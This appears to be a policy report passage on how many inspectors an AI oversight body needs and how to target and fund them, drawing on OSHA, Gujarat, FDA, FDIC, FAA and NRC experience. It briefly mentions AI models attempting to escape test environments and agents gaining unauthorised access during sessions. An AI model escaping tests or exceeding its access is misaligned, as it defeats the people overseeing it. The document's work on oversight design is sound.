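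The researchers then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have averted by inspecting different workplaces. Inspecting those where a visit would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many as OSHA's actual choices did. Inspecting those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well.

Choosing the workplace where an inspection would prevent the most injuries can give a different answer from choosing the one where the most injuries are expected. Suppose 40 serious injuries are expected at a factory and an inspection would prevent two, while 25 are expected at a warehouse and an inspection would prevent five. Under the first rule the inspector visits the warehouse, and under the second the factory. The second rule is easier to apply because an agency can forecast injuries from past records, whereas it needs random inspections to estimate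 how many a visit would prevent. Only the random inspections could show that the easier rule worked almost as well.

In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the researchers urged OSHA to adopt such methods. The doubling is their most favourable estimate, and it assumes choices that OSHA never made. If employers learned that reported injuries brought inspectors, some would probably report fewer. The data are already poor, and the inspector general has found that OSHA doesn't effectively enforce its reporting requirements and has "an incomplete view of workplace injury and illness", according to AIHA's *Office of Inspector General Outlines “Significant Challenges” for OSHA, MSHA* (2026).

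Past injuries can mislead inspectors even when the records are accurate. An older post on the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that choosing by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully, while missing firms that hide injuries and firms whose hazards haven't seriously hurt anyone yet. This last group is the most worrying for AI, because inspectors hope to act before the first catastrophe.

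### More inspections in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when a regulator inspects more often in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They had also run the Gujarat auditor experiment, and worked with the same state pollution regulator. They randomly picked some plants from a sample of 960 and doubled those plants' inspection rate, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The extra visits also had to be random, so inspectors couldn't direct them at the plants they suspected most.

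Duflo and colleagues reported that the change made these plants more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, but improved their compliance only slightly.

The researchers' explanation is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. Gujarat's inspectors normally concentrate on suspected heavy polluters. Half the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those that inspectors expect to be the dirtiest may get ten. Duflo and colleagues built a statistical model of these choices and estimated that visits the regulator chose cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random visits.

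That estimate comes from simulations, so it is less certain than the finding that compliance barely changed. It also reflects how the regulator punishes violations. An earlier version of the study, by Duflo and colleagues, found that the regulator reserved most of its costly measures for extreme polluters, and that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one. A random visit might uncover a moderate violation without leading to any consequence that would make the plant change. Random visits might have achieved more if the regulator had penalised moderate violations.

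The Gujarat result weakens the case for a baseline inspection of AI developers, because the extra visits there were meant to bring plants up to a prescribed minimum number of inspections. A guaranteed visit can ensure that no company is missed but still change very little if inspectors look at the wrong things or the company faces no consequences.

### Inspectors' judgement and the luck of the draw

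Random inspections clearly helped in the American studies and did little in Gujarat, perhaps partly because the workplaces were drawn from different pools. The programme that Johnson and colleagues studied had already limited its list to dangerous workplaces, so even a random choice sent inspectors somewhere with injuries to prevent. In Gujarat, many of the extra visits went to plants that inspectors would normally have skipped, often with some justification.

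The Gujarat study is good evidence for letting inspectors use their judgement, especially since they had little information. Duflo and colleagues say the regulator had poor knowledge of plants' pollution, and they expect better monitoring to reduce emissions. Inspectors notice things that a database leaves out, such as a manager who suddenly can't find the records. They can also act on a tip the same week, without waiting for the new data a formula would need.

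The main objection to relying on inspectors' judgement is that they may never discover their mistakes. If they visit only the plants they suspect, the violations they find seem to confirm their suspicions, and they learn nothing about the other plants. Judgement also leaves room for favouritism, and a company that gets ten visits while its competitor gets none can't easily check the reasons. OSHA limits this discretion by requiring "objective or neutral selection criteria" for planned inspections. For construction, its national office sends each local office a list of randomly selected projects.

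Suppose inspectors supervise 100 plants and can visit ten a year. They suspect 20 of them, and half of those have a serious violation, as do one in ten of the other 80. Visiting ten suspected plants would find five violators on average, while visiting ten plants chosen at random from all 100 would find fewer than two. But eight of the 18 violators are at plants that nobody suspects, and inspectors who visit only suspected plants would never find them.

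If the inspectors instead gave two of the ten visits to randomly chosen unsuspected plants, they would find 4.2 violators a year rather than five. But they would gradually learn how common violations are at those 80 plants, and no plant could be sure of escaping a visit. This trade-off seems worthwhile, especially where risks change so quickly that last year's suspicions are soon out of date. A smaller random share might be enough in a stable industry with good records.

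### Too few developers to predict from

An AI inspectorate couldn't build a model like the one Johnson and colleagues used, because it would have data from only about 13 developers. With so few developers, a randomised trial probably couldn't show whether inspections reduce incidents either. If 12 developers each reported five incidents a year without inspections, and inspectors visited six of them chosen at random, the uninspected six would report about 150 incidents over five years. The inspected six would report about 137 if inspections worked as well as OSHA's. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about four times in ten. The trial would also leave half the industry uninspected for five years, which no government should accept.

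This example is optimistic because it assumes the developers are otherwise alike and all count incidents the same way. A hospital admission is fairly easy to define, but companies could reasonably disagree about whether a model's failed attempt to escape a test environment is an incident. Past incidents may also be a poor guide to a new model with abilities that earlier ones lacked. Inspectors most want to prevent a catastrophe, but there are no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood.

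With so few developers, however, the inspectorate could visit them all and use targeting to decide what to examine at each one. A developer may have records of thousands of agent sessions, permission changes and safeguard tests, which is enough to sample. If inspectors drew 300 agent sessions at random and found unauthorised access in six, they could estimate the rate at about 2%, and probably between 1% and 4%. They could then look harder at the teams or tools where it was most common, while still drawing some sessions at random. This rate would measure how often agents break the rules but not how serious the violations are, and a single break-in like the one at Hugging Face can matter more than hundreds of minor violations.

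## Two documented failures: infant formula in 2021-22 and Signature Bank in 2023

Two American regulators have had to explain in detail how they missed trouble at companies they already supervised. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food and medicines, took 102 days to inspect an infant formula plant after an insider complained. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises some banks, was short of examiners for years at Signature Bank of New York, which collapsed in March 2023. The FDA mainly failed to get warnings to the right people. The FDIC lacked staff, but the shortage explains less of its failure than its own account suggests.

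### A complaint archived by mistake

Before 2022 Abbott Laboratories had about 40% of the American infant formula market, and it made about 40% of its American supply at one plant in Sturgis, Michigan. That plant therefore supplied roughly one in six formula-fed babies. Powdered formula can carry Cronobacter, a bacterium that rarely makes anyone ill but can kill very young infants.

*The Food and Drug Administration's Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the FDA's parent department, describes how the FDA mishandled the first warning from an insider. A whistleblower's lawyer sent a complaint about Sturgis to the Labor Department, which emailed it on 19 February 2021 to an FDA inbox for such complaints. The post of national coordinator, who is supposed to monitor that inbox, was vacant from January 2020 until August 2021,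 and someone covering it alongside other duties archived the email by mistake. The FDA found the complaint only after a press inquiry and passed it to its inspection office on 7 June 2022, 473 days after it arrived.

The FDA had also suspended routine inspections from 16 March 2020 to 30 June 2021 because of the pandemic. It skipped the visit to Sturgis planned for September 2020, so its inspectors did not go there for two years. This was a coverage gap by the FDA's normal practice of inspecting formula plants every year, but not by the law at the time, which required a visit only once every three years.

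During those two years Abbott twice found Cronobacter in finished formula. It didn't have to tell the FDA because it hadn't distributed the batches. Inspectors learned of both results only when they returned on 20 September 2021. They also found that Abbott wasn't keeping the plant clean and that some workers hadn't washed their hands properly. The same day, another part of the FDA received a report that a baby had caught Cronobacter after drinking formula from Sturgis. The staff who handled the report didn't know that colleagues were at the plant, and the inspectors heard about the report only after they had finished the inspection.

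### From complaint to recall

The whistleblower's lawyer tried again on 21 October 2021, sending printed copies of the complaint by courier to seven FDA officials, including the acting commissioner. The lawyer also emailed it to several district directors, their staff and the medical director for infant formula. The agency's own review, FDA (2022), confirms that the printed copies sent to its leaders at headquarters didn't reach them. Officials said the likely cause was staffing problems in the mailroom during the pandemic.

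| Date | Days since the complaint | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2021 | 0 | District staff acknowledge the email, and the FDA starts planning an inspection |
| 4 November | 14 | Staff discuss the complaint with the FDA's criminal investigators |
| 8 November | 18 | Staff discuss it with the inspector who visited in September |
| 1 December | 41 | The FDA receives a report of an infant's death that might be linked to the plant |
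| 7 December | 47 | The FDA asks to interview the whistleblower |
| 22 December | 62 | The interview takes place |
| 30 December | 70 | The FDA tells Abbott to expect inspectors on 3 January, and Abbott reports a COVID-19 outbreak |
| 31 January 2022 | 102 | The inspection begins |
| 14 February | 116 | The complaint reaches the acting commissioner |
| 17 February | 119 | Abbott recalls formula and stops production |

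The people who had the email planned an inspection. But no procedure told them to alert anyone who could have sped it up, because the FDA handled whistleblower complaints the same way as ordinary consumer complaints. A former deputy commissioner later told Congress that staff should have passed the emails to his office very quickly.

The outbreak at the plant accounts for 28 of the 102 days, since inspectors would otherwise have arrived on 3 January. They eventually went in during the outbreak, so they could perhaps have done so earlier. The longest delay was the 47 days before the FDA asked for an interview, and the inspector general points out that nothing prevented it from inspecting the plant before the interview. The 102 days included 68 working days. OSHA aims to start inspecting within five working days of a formal complaint about a serious hazard, but the FDA had no deadline for its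 most urgent inspections.

Within a week of entering the plant, inspectors had swab results suggesting that Cronobacter was present, and Abbott began its recall two days after the last results were confirmed. The FDA can order a formula recall itself but hadn't done so in 30 years, and it didn't need to here.

It is much less clear what harm the delay caused. The FDA counted four infants who fell ill after consuming formula from Sturgis, and two of them died, but genetic tests didn't match the bacteria from patients to those in the plant. The inspector general's draft had suggested that a faster response might have prevented these illnesses. The final report drops this claim, although it notes that an internal FDA evaluation in March 2022 had concluded that the four cases pointed to a common source. The timeline is good evidence of how the FDA handled the complaint, but it doesn't show that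 the delay caused any deaths.

### Too few inspectors at the FDA?

In fiscal 2021 the FDA had the equivalent of 19 full-time staff working on infant formula, five of them in its inspection office. In its own review, the FDA said that a shortage of investigators and other experts stopped it from inspecting formula plants thoroughly and responding quickly to complaints.

The figures give only limited support to this explanation. The inspector general found 20 formula plants that the FDA had scheduled for inspection in each of four years. If two inspectors spent five days at each plant, the visits would take 200 working days a year, or about one full-time inspector's work. Preparation and reports might triple that, which would still leave two of the five inspectors for urgent work. The two-person team is an assumption, and the FDA hasn't published how busy its inspectors were that autumn. But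 between late May and December 2022, the FDA found time to inspect Sturgis six more times and spent 51 days there.

The FDA had few other complaints about the Sturgis plant to sort through alongside the whistleblower's. It recorded 19 consumer complaints in the three years before the recall and 148 in the four and a half months after it. A permanent coordinator might have found the archived email, but more inspectors wouldn't have.

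Another possible explanation is that the FDA knew enough in September 2021 and chose not to press Abbott. Inspectors had seen the dirty conditions and the two positive tests, and they left Abbott to correct the problems voluntarily. But when they returned in January, Abbott had fixed four of the five problems they had listed and nearly finished fixing the fifth. Voluntary correction mostly worked for the recorded faults, but it did not address the insider's allegations, which those inspectors hadn't seen.

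The later complaints are harder to classify. FDA policy called for immediate follow-up of any complaint about infant formula. But of the 62 complaints the inspector general checked, staff had marked 40 for review at the next inspection. Those 40 waited an average of 188 days, compared with nine days for the 18 marked as immediate. Guidance against testing recalled formula may explain some of the difference. The inspector general couldn't establish the reasons because staff hadn't consistently recorded them.

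### What the FDA changed

The FDA accepted all nine of the inspector general's recommendations. The table lists the six that deal most directly with passing on warnings and acting on them, with their status in September 2026 according to the HHS Office of Inspector General.

| Recommended change | Status |
|---|---|
| Train other staff to cover the coordinator's duties, including the inbox | Closed April 2025 |
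| Report regularly to senior leaders on open whistleblower complaints | Closed January 2025 |
| Tell inspectors at a plant about new complaints as they come in | Closed September 2025 |
| Forward all illness reports to the coordinator, or set criteria for choosing them | Closed December 2024, with an acceptable alternative |
| Decide how and when to do urgent inspections in a public health emergency | Closed April 2026 |
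| Write procedures for ordering a formula recall | Open |

The other three are closed too, but one was only for the FDA to keep seeking a legal requirement that companies report contaminated batches they haven't distributed, and closing it didn't create that requirement.

Steven Solomon, who led the FDA's review, said that by September 2022 the agency was sorting whistleblower complaints and sending them to the right leaders regardless of how the complaints arrived (Medical Xpress (2022)). A memo now specifies which formula incidents staff must report to agency leaders, who gets the report and which office sends it. Fortune (2024) reported that the FDA has also created a group of investigators who work only on infant formula and other critical foods, and has started to improve its tracking of paper mail. The memo would be the easiest of these changes for an AI inspectorate to copy, since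 it needs no new staff. When the inspector general published its audit, it hadn't tested whether the new complaint procedures worked.

It also criticised the FDA's timetable, under which 19 of the 20 plants were each due for inspection in the same two weeks every year. A former Sturgis supervisor told Politico that staff prepared so heavily for audits that the plant became "a movie set". The FDA says it now tries to avoid inspecting a plant in the same month as the year before.

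### A bank that outgrew its examiners

Signature Bank lent mainly to businesses and property investors. In 2019 it launched a payment platform that attracted many cryptocurrency firms. Its assets grew from $50.6 billion at the end of 2019 to $118.4 billion at the end of 2021, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General (2023). By the end of 2022 about 90% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with an average of about 44% at American banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Uninsured depositors have the most reason to withdraw their money if the bank seems to be in trouble. Signature's deposits were also concentrated, with about 60 clients holding some 40% of them at the end of 2021.

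On 10 March 2023, the day California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank, customers withdrew $18.6 billion from Signature, a fifth of its deposits. New York's regulator closed Signature two days later. Its failure was the third-largest in American banking history at the time, and the FDIC estimated the cost to its insurance fund at about $2.5 billion.

The FDIC's chief risk officer reviewed the agency's supervision of Signature Bank and published the results in April 2023. The New York region had 61 examiner posts for large institutions, and since 2020 an average of 40% of them, about 24, had been vacant or filled by temporary staff, according to BNN Bloomberg. The team dedicated to Signature had vacancies and constant turnover from 2017 until the bank failed. New York managers had raised the problem with headquarters several times since 2020, according to FindKnowDo's *FDIC Finds Poor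 Management and Lack of Oversight Causes of Signature Bank*.

### Late letters and unfinished reviews

After reviewing part of a bank, FDIC examiners discuss their findings with its managers and then set them out in a letter. The letter should generally take 50 to 60 days from the discussion. At Signature, 24 of 36 such letters took 100 days or more, according to the House Financial Services Committee (2023).

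Delays matter more when a company is changing fast. Signature's assets grew by 60% in 2021. At that rate, the bank would have grown by about 14% in the 100 days a letter took to arrive. In the same time, an AI developer that releases several models a year might have replaced the model the letter described.

One letter concerned how Signature governed its cryptocurrency business. Examiners finished their visit on 13 May 2022, but the FDIC didn't send the letter until 23 January 2023, seven weeks after Signature announced it was reducing its exposure to cryptocurrency. If the FDIC had sent the letter within sixty days of the visit, it would have gone out by mid-July 2022, about a week before cryptocurrency deposits first strained the bank's cash that year.

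The FDIC admitted that some reviews "were not completed timely or at all" (Quartz's *The FDIC says it didn't have the staff to regulate Signature Bank*). The 2022 review of Signature's liquidity, meaning its ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back, was still a draft when the bank ran out of cash.

### What the examiners already knew

FDIC examiners had recorded concerns about Signature's uninsured deposits since at least 2018. The FDIC rates banks from 1 (best) to 5, both overall and on six aspects, including liquidity and management. In a letter of 6 July 2020, it lowered Signature's liquidity rating to 3 and instructed the board to develop a proper test of how the bank would cope with heavy withdrawals and a comprehensive plan for raising emergency funds. The House committee dates the downgrade to 2017, but the inspector general quotes the 2020 letter, which is better evidence.

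That instruction was still open when the bank failed 32 months later, as were 11 liquidity recommendations from the same round of examinations. Signature had three open matters for its board and 49 other open recommendations in total, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* (2023). During its last weekend, the bank struggled to find assets it could pledge for a loan from the Federal Reserve, a problem an emergency funding plan should have prepared it for.

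Signature's overall rating nevertheless stayed at 2, or satisfactory, until the day before it failed. The FDIC later concluded that it should have lowered the management rating to 3 as early as the second half of 2021, according to RV Times' *FDIC*. A lower management rating would probably have lowered the overall rating and helped justify an enforcement action. Such actions ranged from an informal agreement signed by the bank to a cease-and-desist order or fines.

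### Whether a full team would have saved Signature

The argument that more staff wouldn't have helped is much stronger for Signature than for Sturgis, because lowering a rating takes a decision by people who already have the evidence. The inspector general similarly attributes the late work to staffing and the missed downgrades to the FDIC's approach to changing ratings between its regular reports. If the FDIC had sent a 100-day letter in 60 days, Signature would have received it 40 days earlier, but the liquidity instruction was open for more than two and a half years.

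The FDIC also has an interest in blaming a staff shortage, because that supports a request for a bigger budget, whereas admitting to timid supervision would support replacing its managers. FindKnowDo points out that the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank discussed a change in supervisory culture, which the FDIC's report hardly mentions. Still, the FDIC didn't invent the shortage afterwards, because New York managers had complained about it for years. Its report also acknowledges that it could have been "more forward-looking and forceful", according to Fox Business' *Signature Bank collapse blamed on 'poor management,' FDIC report says*.

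Staffing and firmness probably affected each other. Managers need recent evidence to confront a bank, and in 2022 those supervising Signature had no finished liquidity review. Examiners new to a team may also hesitate to challenge executives who know the bank far better. But the 2020 letter had already identified the right weakness, so a full team would have helped most if its managers had also been willing to escalate.

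Even a firm regulator might not have saved a bank that lost a fifth of its deposits in a day. A tested funding plan would have improved its chances, though we can only guess by how much.

The inspector general made six recommendations, which the FDIC planned to carry out by the end of March 2024. Only the one on how to attract, retain and allocate staff was still open in February 2026 (FDIC Office of Inspector General), which suggests that filling posts is harder than revising guidance and training examiners.

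### Silicon Valley Bank changes teams

The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank and the FDIC's report on Signature both found that supervisors had failed to keep up with each bank's growth, according to FedFin's *FDIC Blames Signature Governance, Clarifies Failure Scenario*. The Fed assigns banks to supervisory teams by size. It moved Silicon Valley Bank from the team for regional banks to the team for large banks in 2021, as the bank passed $100 billion in assets.

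A handover like this comes at a bad time because the company is growing quickly, the old team expects to stop supervising it, and the new team has yet to learn how it works. An AI inspectorate would create the same problem if it assigned small and large developers to different teams, for example by dividing them at New York's $500 million revenue threshold. The safest arrangement is probably to keep the old team in charge until the new one has completed a full examination.

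### Numbers, routing and unwillingness to act

An inspectorate can't tell whether it needs more inspectors just from how long a company went unexamined. It would learn more by timing three stages separately.

A body can measure its routing by how long a warning waits before someone who can open an inspection reads it. At the FDA, the first Sturgis complaint waited 473 days and the second less than a day. An average would describe neither case well, so the longest waits are a better measure. Hiring more inspectors does almost nothing to shorten these waits, but one vacancy in the office that sorts complaints can make them much longer.

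A lack of staff may explain delays between reading the warning and finishing the inspection, but only if the inspectors were busy with other work. The vacancies in New York make a shortage there hard to dispute. The 47 days that the FDA took to request an interview are less clear evidence of a shortage, and the inspector general partly attributed the slow start to the lack of a deadline. Records of how inspectors spent those weeks would show whether a shortage caused the delay.

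Unwillingness to act shows up in the last stage, between a written finding and its correction or a penalty. A long wait isn't always a failure, since some problems take time to fix and the company may be making real progress. Inspectors should therefore record why they are leaving a finding open, and someone outside the team should read their reasons. Signature's examiners kept repeating their concerns about liquidity while the bank grew, and a reader from another office might have been less willing to accept this.

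An inspectorate that does well at all three stages can still have gaps if it lacks legal powers. The law did not require Abbott to disclose its contaminated batches, and the FDA had no authority to make many food companies provide records remotely while an outbreak kept inspectors away.

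## How many inspectors are needed, and how to pay for them

An AI inspection body supervising eight frontier developers would need roughly 65 to 70 inspectors. That estimate depends on guesses about how long each task takes and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Older inspectorates offer a good method for making such an estimate, but their ratios of inspectors to companies are much less useful.

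### Staff per company

The table compares the main bodies described so far and adds the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* counts 251 front-line inspectors of aircraft and parts manufacturers. The figure for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is converted from staff hours. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) gives 279,469 hours of inspection-related work at power reactors in 2025, or 5,081 for each site. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives about 1,481 productive hours a year for each employee, so the work took the equivalent of 189 people.

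| Body | Inspectors or testers | What they cover | Staff for each | Yearly budget | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | A selection from about 13 developers | About 8 | About £66 million | Taxpayers, under a four-year settlement |
| EU AI Office, enforcement units | 72 | More than 30 companies | About 2 | – | EU budget |
| US federal testing centre | 20 to 30 | 5 developers with agreements in May 2026 | 4 to 6 | $10 million | Taxpayers, year by year |
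| New York's DIGIT | Probably under 30 | About 7 developers | Up to 4 | $10.4 million | Developers |
| NRC, reactor inspection | About 189 | 55 sites | 3.4 | $971.5 million for the whole agency | Mostly the industry |
| FAA, manufacturing | 251 | 1,312 manufacturers | 0.2 | – | Federal budget |
| FDA, infant formula | 19, including 5 in the inspection office | 20 plants | About 1 | – | Federal budget |
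| IAEA safeguards | Perhaps 140 to 280 | Over 1,400 sites | 0.1 to 0.2 | $65 million in 1993 | Member countries |
| OSHA and state partners | 1,651 | 12 million workplaces | 1 per 7,300 | – | Federal and state budgets |

Dashes mark work whose cost is part of a larger budget or comes from several.

These ratios don't transfer directly to AI developers, because a "site" can be a corner shop or a nuclear plant. They also reflect what governments paid for, which may differ greatly from what the work required. OSHA's ratio of one inspector per 7,300 workplaces resulted from many budgets, and nobody designed it as a safe minimum.

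Some bodies also get outsiders to do much of the work. The FAA has 8,452 designees, such as doctors who examine pilots on its behalf, or about three for every front-line inspector. An AI body that copied the FAA's staffing ratio without also using designees would be badly short of people.

Averages also hide large differences between companies. Of the FAA's 251 manufacturing inspectors, 57 work on large transport aircraft, which very few American companies make. Boeing is by far the biggest of them. A frontier developer has more in common with Boeing than with a maker of seat belts, so 57 inspectors for a handful of companies is probably the most relevant figure in the FAA's plan. But aircraft inspectors can check what a factory builds against an approved design, and AI models have no equivalent of that design.

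### What the FAA got wrong about counting inspectors

The most thorough study of this problem is the National Research Council's *Staffing Standards for Aviation Safety Inspectors* (2007). Congress ordered the study out of concern that the FAA had too few inspectors. The council was part of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science.

To estimate how many inspectors it needed, the FAA first counted what creates work for them, such as airlines, aircraft and pilots. Its staff then estimated how many hours each would require and divided the total by the hours one inspector can work in a year. They separated required work, which national policy sets, from planned work, which local offices choose, and from "demand" work, such as responding to accidents and complaints.

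The method is sound, but the FAA put poor numbers into it. In one spreadsheet, it calculated the hours needed for accidents, incidents and complaints as the number of certified pilots × 0.02 × 11. This seems to mean two cases a year for every 100 pilots, at 11 hours each, so a region with 10,000 pilots would need 2,200 hours. A note beside the formula lists its source as unknown.

Time records include only the work that inspectors did. If a short-staffed office skips 100 inspections, its records leave out the hours those inspections would have taken, and an estimate of staffing needs based on those records will be too low. An AI inspectorate should log the tests and audits it skipped as well as those it completed.

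The council's most serious criticism was that the FAA's models didn't predict the effects of having too few inspectors, such as how large the backlog would grow. Without such predictions, nobody could check whether the recommended numbers were right. The FAA used its model mainly to allocate the inspectors it had, rather than to work out how many it needed.

The National Research Council also examined how eight other public bodies, including the navy and state courts, set their staffing levels, and found no method that the FAA could adapt. It recommended a new model for the FAA's largest group of inspectors, which would cost roughly $0.9 million to $1.2 million, then up to $100,000 a year. For a unit with fewer than 200 inspectors, it thought better time records would be enough. The advice on time records suits an AI inspectorate, which will probably be even smaller.

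The FAA introduced a new staffing model in October 2009, eight months after a fatal Colgan Air crash raised further doubts about the agency's oversight. *FAA Lacks a Reliable Model for Determining the Number of Flight Standards* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2013) found that the new model still didn't work. It used "incomplete, inaccurate and outdated data", according to *FAA should improve safety inspector staffing methods, OIG says* (Safety+Health). A later audit found that the FAA still hadn't acted on three of the council's recommendations, including one to develop performance measures (*FAA needs to assess accuracy of staffing estimates, audit finds*, Transportation Today).

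The FAA now forecasts its staffing needs by multiplying the average time for each activity by the number of activities it expects over the next ten years, and experts adjust the result. This method assumes that inspectors currently spend the right amount of time on each task. If they are rushing because there are too few of them, the forecast will use those rushed times for all ten years.

### A worked example for AI

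The same method gives a simple formula:

inspector posts = total yearly hours ÷ (productive hours per inspector × planned utilisation × share of posts filled).

Productive hours exclude leave, training and general administration. Setting planned utilisation below 100% creates the surge reserve, and the last term allows for vacancies. The workload figures in this example are assumptions, because no AI inspection body has published how long its tasks take.

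| Work | Number a year | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline inspections | 8 developers | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| Model releases | 30 | 600 | 18,000 |
| Complaints | 200 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Incidents | 12 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| All work | | | 66,000 |

A workload of 66,000 hours requires about 69 inspector posts if each inspector has 1,400 productive hours, the body plans to commit 80% of them, and 85% of posts are filled (66,000 ÷ (1,400 × 0.80 × 0.85)). Adding one support post for every two inspector posts brings the total to about 104.

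Eight developers would roughly match the seven American companies counted earlier plus Mistral. The 600 hours for a release would cover four people for 20 working days, the minimum that the evaluators' voluntary standard suggests. The hours for complaints and incidents are guesses.

With 85% of the posts filled, the body would have about 59 inspectors and 82,500 hours a year. It would expect to use 66,000 and keep 16,500 in reserve, enough for another 16 incidents if the right specialists were free.

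Real figures are available for some of the other inputs. The NRC's 1,481 productive hours are slightly above the assumed 1,400, and the agency expects to use about 87.5% of its budgeted staff time in fiscal 2026, close to the assumed 85%. Using these two figures lowers the estimate from 69 inspectors to 64. At the FAA, about 73% of aviation safety staff do work that directly affects safety, and the rest support them. With that ratio, the AI body would need 88 people in total instead of 104.

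The estimate of 4,000 hours per developer is harder to check. The NRC spent about 3,350 hours per site on baseline inspection in 2025, before its latest cuts took effect. Using that figure as well would reduce the estimate to 59 inspectors. But nuclear sites are only a rough guide to AI companies, because inspectors of AI companies would have to write many of their own procedures and rewrite them as the models changed.

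### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from 69 posts and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Inspector posts |
|---|---|
| Twice as many hours for each baseline inspection | 103 |
| Only 60% of posts filled | 98 |
| 13 developers instead of 8 | 90 |
| Twice as many releases | 88 |
| Twice as many incidents | 82 |
| Twice as many complaints | 74 |
| 95% utilisation instead of 80% | 58 |

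The hours per baseline inspection matter most, and they are also among the least certain inputs. They are partly a political choice, since a government can decide how closely to inspect each company. The vacancy rate matters second most. Filling only 60% of posts has a precedent at the FDIC, which filled that share of its examiner posts for large banks in New York with permanent staff. Planning for 95% utilisation seems to save 11 posts, but it would cause long waits whenever urgent work arrived.

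The body would need 139 inspectors if every task took twice as long as assumed, and 35 if every task took half as long. A new inspectorate could narrow this range considerably within a year by carefully recording how long tasks take.

Automated testing might reduce the hours for each release, but probably by less than its supporters hope. The Institute for Progress points out that evaluators have to experiment to find the setup in which a model performs best, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed. Suppose 400 of the 600 hours go on running tests and 200 on reading results. If automation cut the running time to 100 hours but doubled the reading time to 400, the total would fall only to 500, saving about three posts.

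Another AI model could do much of the reading, but it shouldn't come from the developer under inspection, and inspectors would still have to check a sample of its judgements. Even if testing releases took no staff time, the body would need 50 inspectors for its other work.

### Beside the published estimates

Pour Demain calls for 160 EU staff, well above the 88 to 104 in the example. But with 13 developers and 60 releases a year, the formula gives 109 inspectors, or about 164 people with the more generous level of support. The match is partly luck, since Pour Demain may have counted different work, but it suggests 160 is a reasonable figure for a growing industry.

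The Institute for Progress assumes that each person costs $350,000 a year, so 88 to 104 people would cost $31 million to $36 million a year. Its allowances for overheads, contractors and computing raise the total to between $40 million and $47 million. That is about half of the $84 million it budgets for a fully equipped American centre, which would also set standards and study foreign competitors. The federal centre's current funding of $10 million would cover less than a quarter of the $40 million to $47 million.

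The institute also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain does. This figure is a poor guide to how much the United States needs to spend, because testing GPT-6 Astra takes about as many hours there as in Britain.

### A small team, or no inspectorate

There is a good case for keeping the team small. Finding a way past a model's safeguards depends more on the inspectors' talent than on how many there are, and Britain's hundred or so technical staff have found major gaps in every leading model they tested. Few people can do this work, so a government that hired 70 of them quickly would probably have to lower its standards or take people from developers' own safety teams. A small group can also keep secrets more easily.

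This argument is much stronger for testing models than for audits and complaints. On the example's assumptions, a body with 30 inspector posts would have about 28,600 hours a year. It could test all 30 releases, but the remaining hours would cover only a third of the baseline inspections, with nothing left for complaints or incidents. A small team makes sense for a body like Britain's institute, which only has to test and advise, but it would be too small for a regulator that promises to examine every developer.

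Some people would rather have no public inspectorate. They can argue that officials will always lag behind the technology, and that government approval may make customers and investors less careful. An inspectorate with access to every leading model would also be an attractive target for spies. Courts and private auditors could pressure companies instead, without a permanent bureaucracy.

Lawsuits mostly come after the harm, and a company may be unable to pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Private auditors need public officials to check their work. Relying on lawsuits and private auditors therefore reduces the number of government inspectors needed, but some are still necessary.

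The objection that governments could abuse inspections for political ends is harder to answer. In 2026 the White House removed a director of the federal testing centre after four days and stopped the centre from publishing. A government that treats testers this way could also use compulsory inspections to punish companies it dislikes. Publishing results and protecting the director from political dismissal would reduce this risk, but a country that can't guarantee either has good reason to limit its inspectorate's powers.

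### Annual budgets, longer settlements and fees

Annual budgets give elected politicians the most control, but they leave inspectors the least certain about future funding. Congress gave the federal centre the same $10 million in three successive years while its work grew. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants the centre to attract talented people for "tours of duty". But a manager with a one-year budget can't safely promise anyone a three-year post.

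Britain's four-year settlement is better for hiring and for long research projects, but the amount is fixed in advance. The £240 million has to last until spring 2030, and the number of large models may have grown several times over by then. A future government could also reopen the settlement.

Regulators can charge the industry supervisory fees, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. Of its $971.5 million budget for fiscal 2026, taxpayers cover $152.6 million for activities such as international work and fee exemptions for nonprofit colleges. The NRC expects to collect almost all the rest from the companies it regulates, with $188.2 million coming from hourly charges of $337 and $630.6 million from annual fees. The annual fee for each of the 95 power reactors is $5.55 million.

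If eight AI developers split the $40 million to $47 million equally, each would pay $5 million to $6 million, about what a nuclear operator pays in fees for one reactor.

Fees don't protect the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) from politicians, because Congress still decides how much it may spend. In 2025 the agency left some reactor inspections unfinished because of the federal shutdown that began on 1 October. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 is about 8% lower, with 7% fewer staff (American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less*). At a Senate hearing on that budget, Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the cuts would weaken oversight at an agency that had already lost many staff. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in his opening remarks that the agency was still fulfilling its mission because it was "working smarter, not harder" (American Nuclear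 Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026)).

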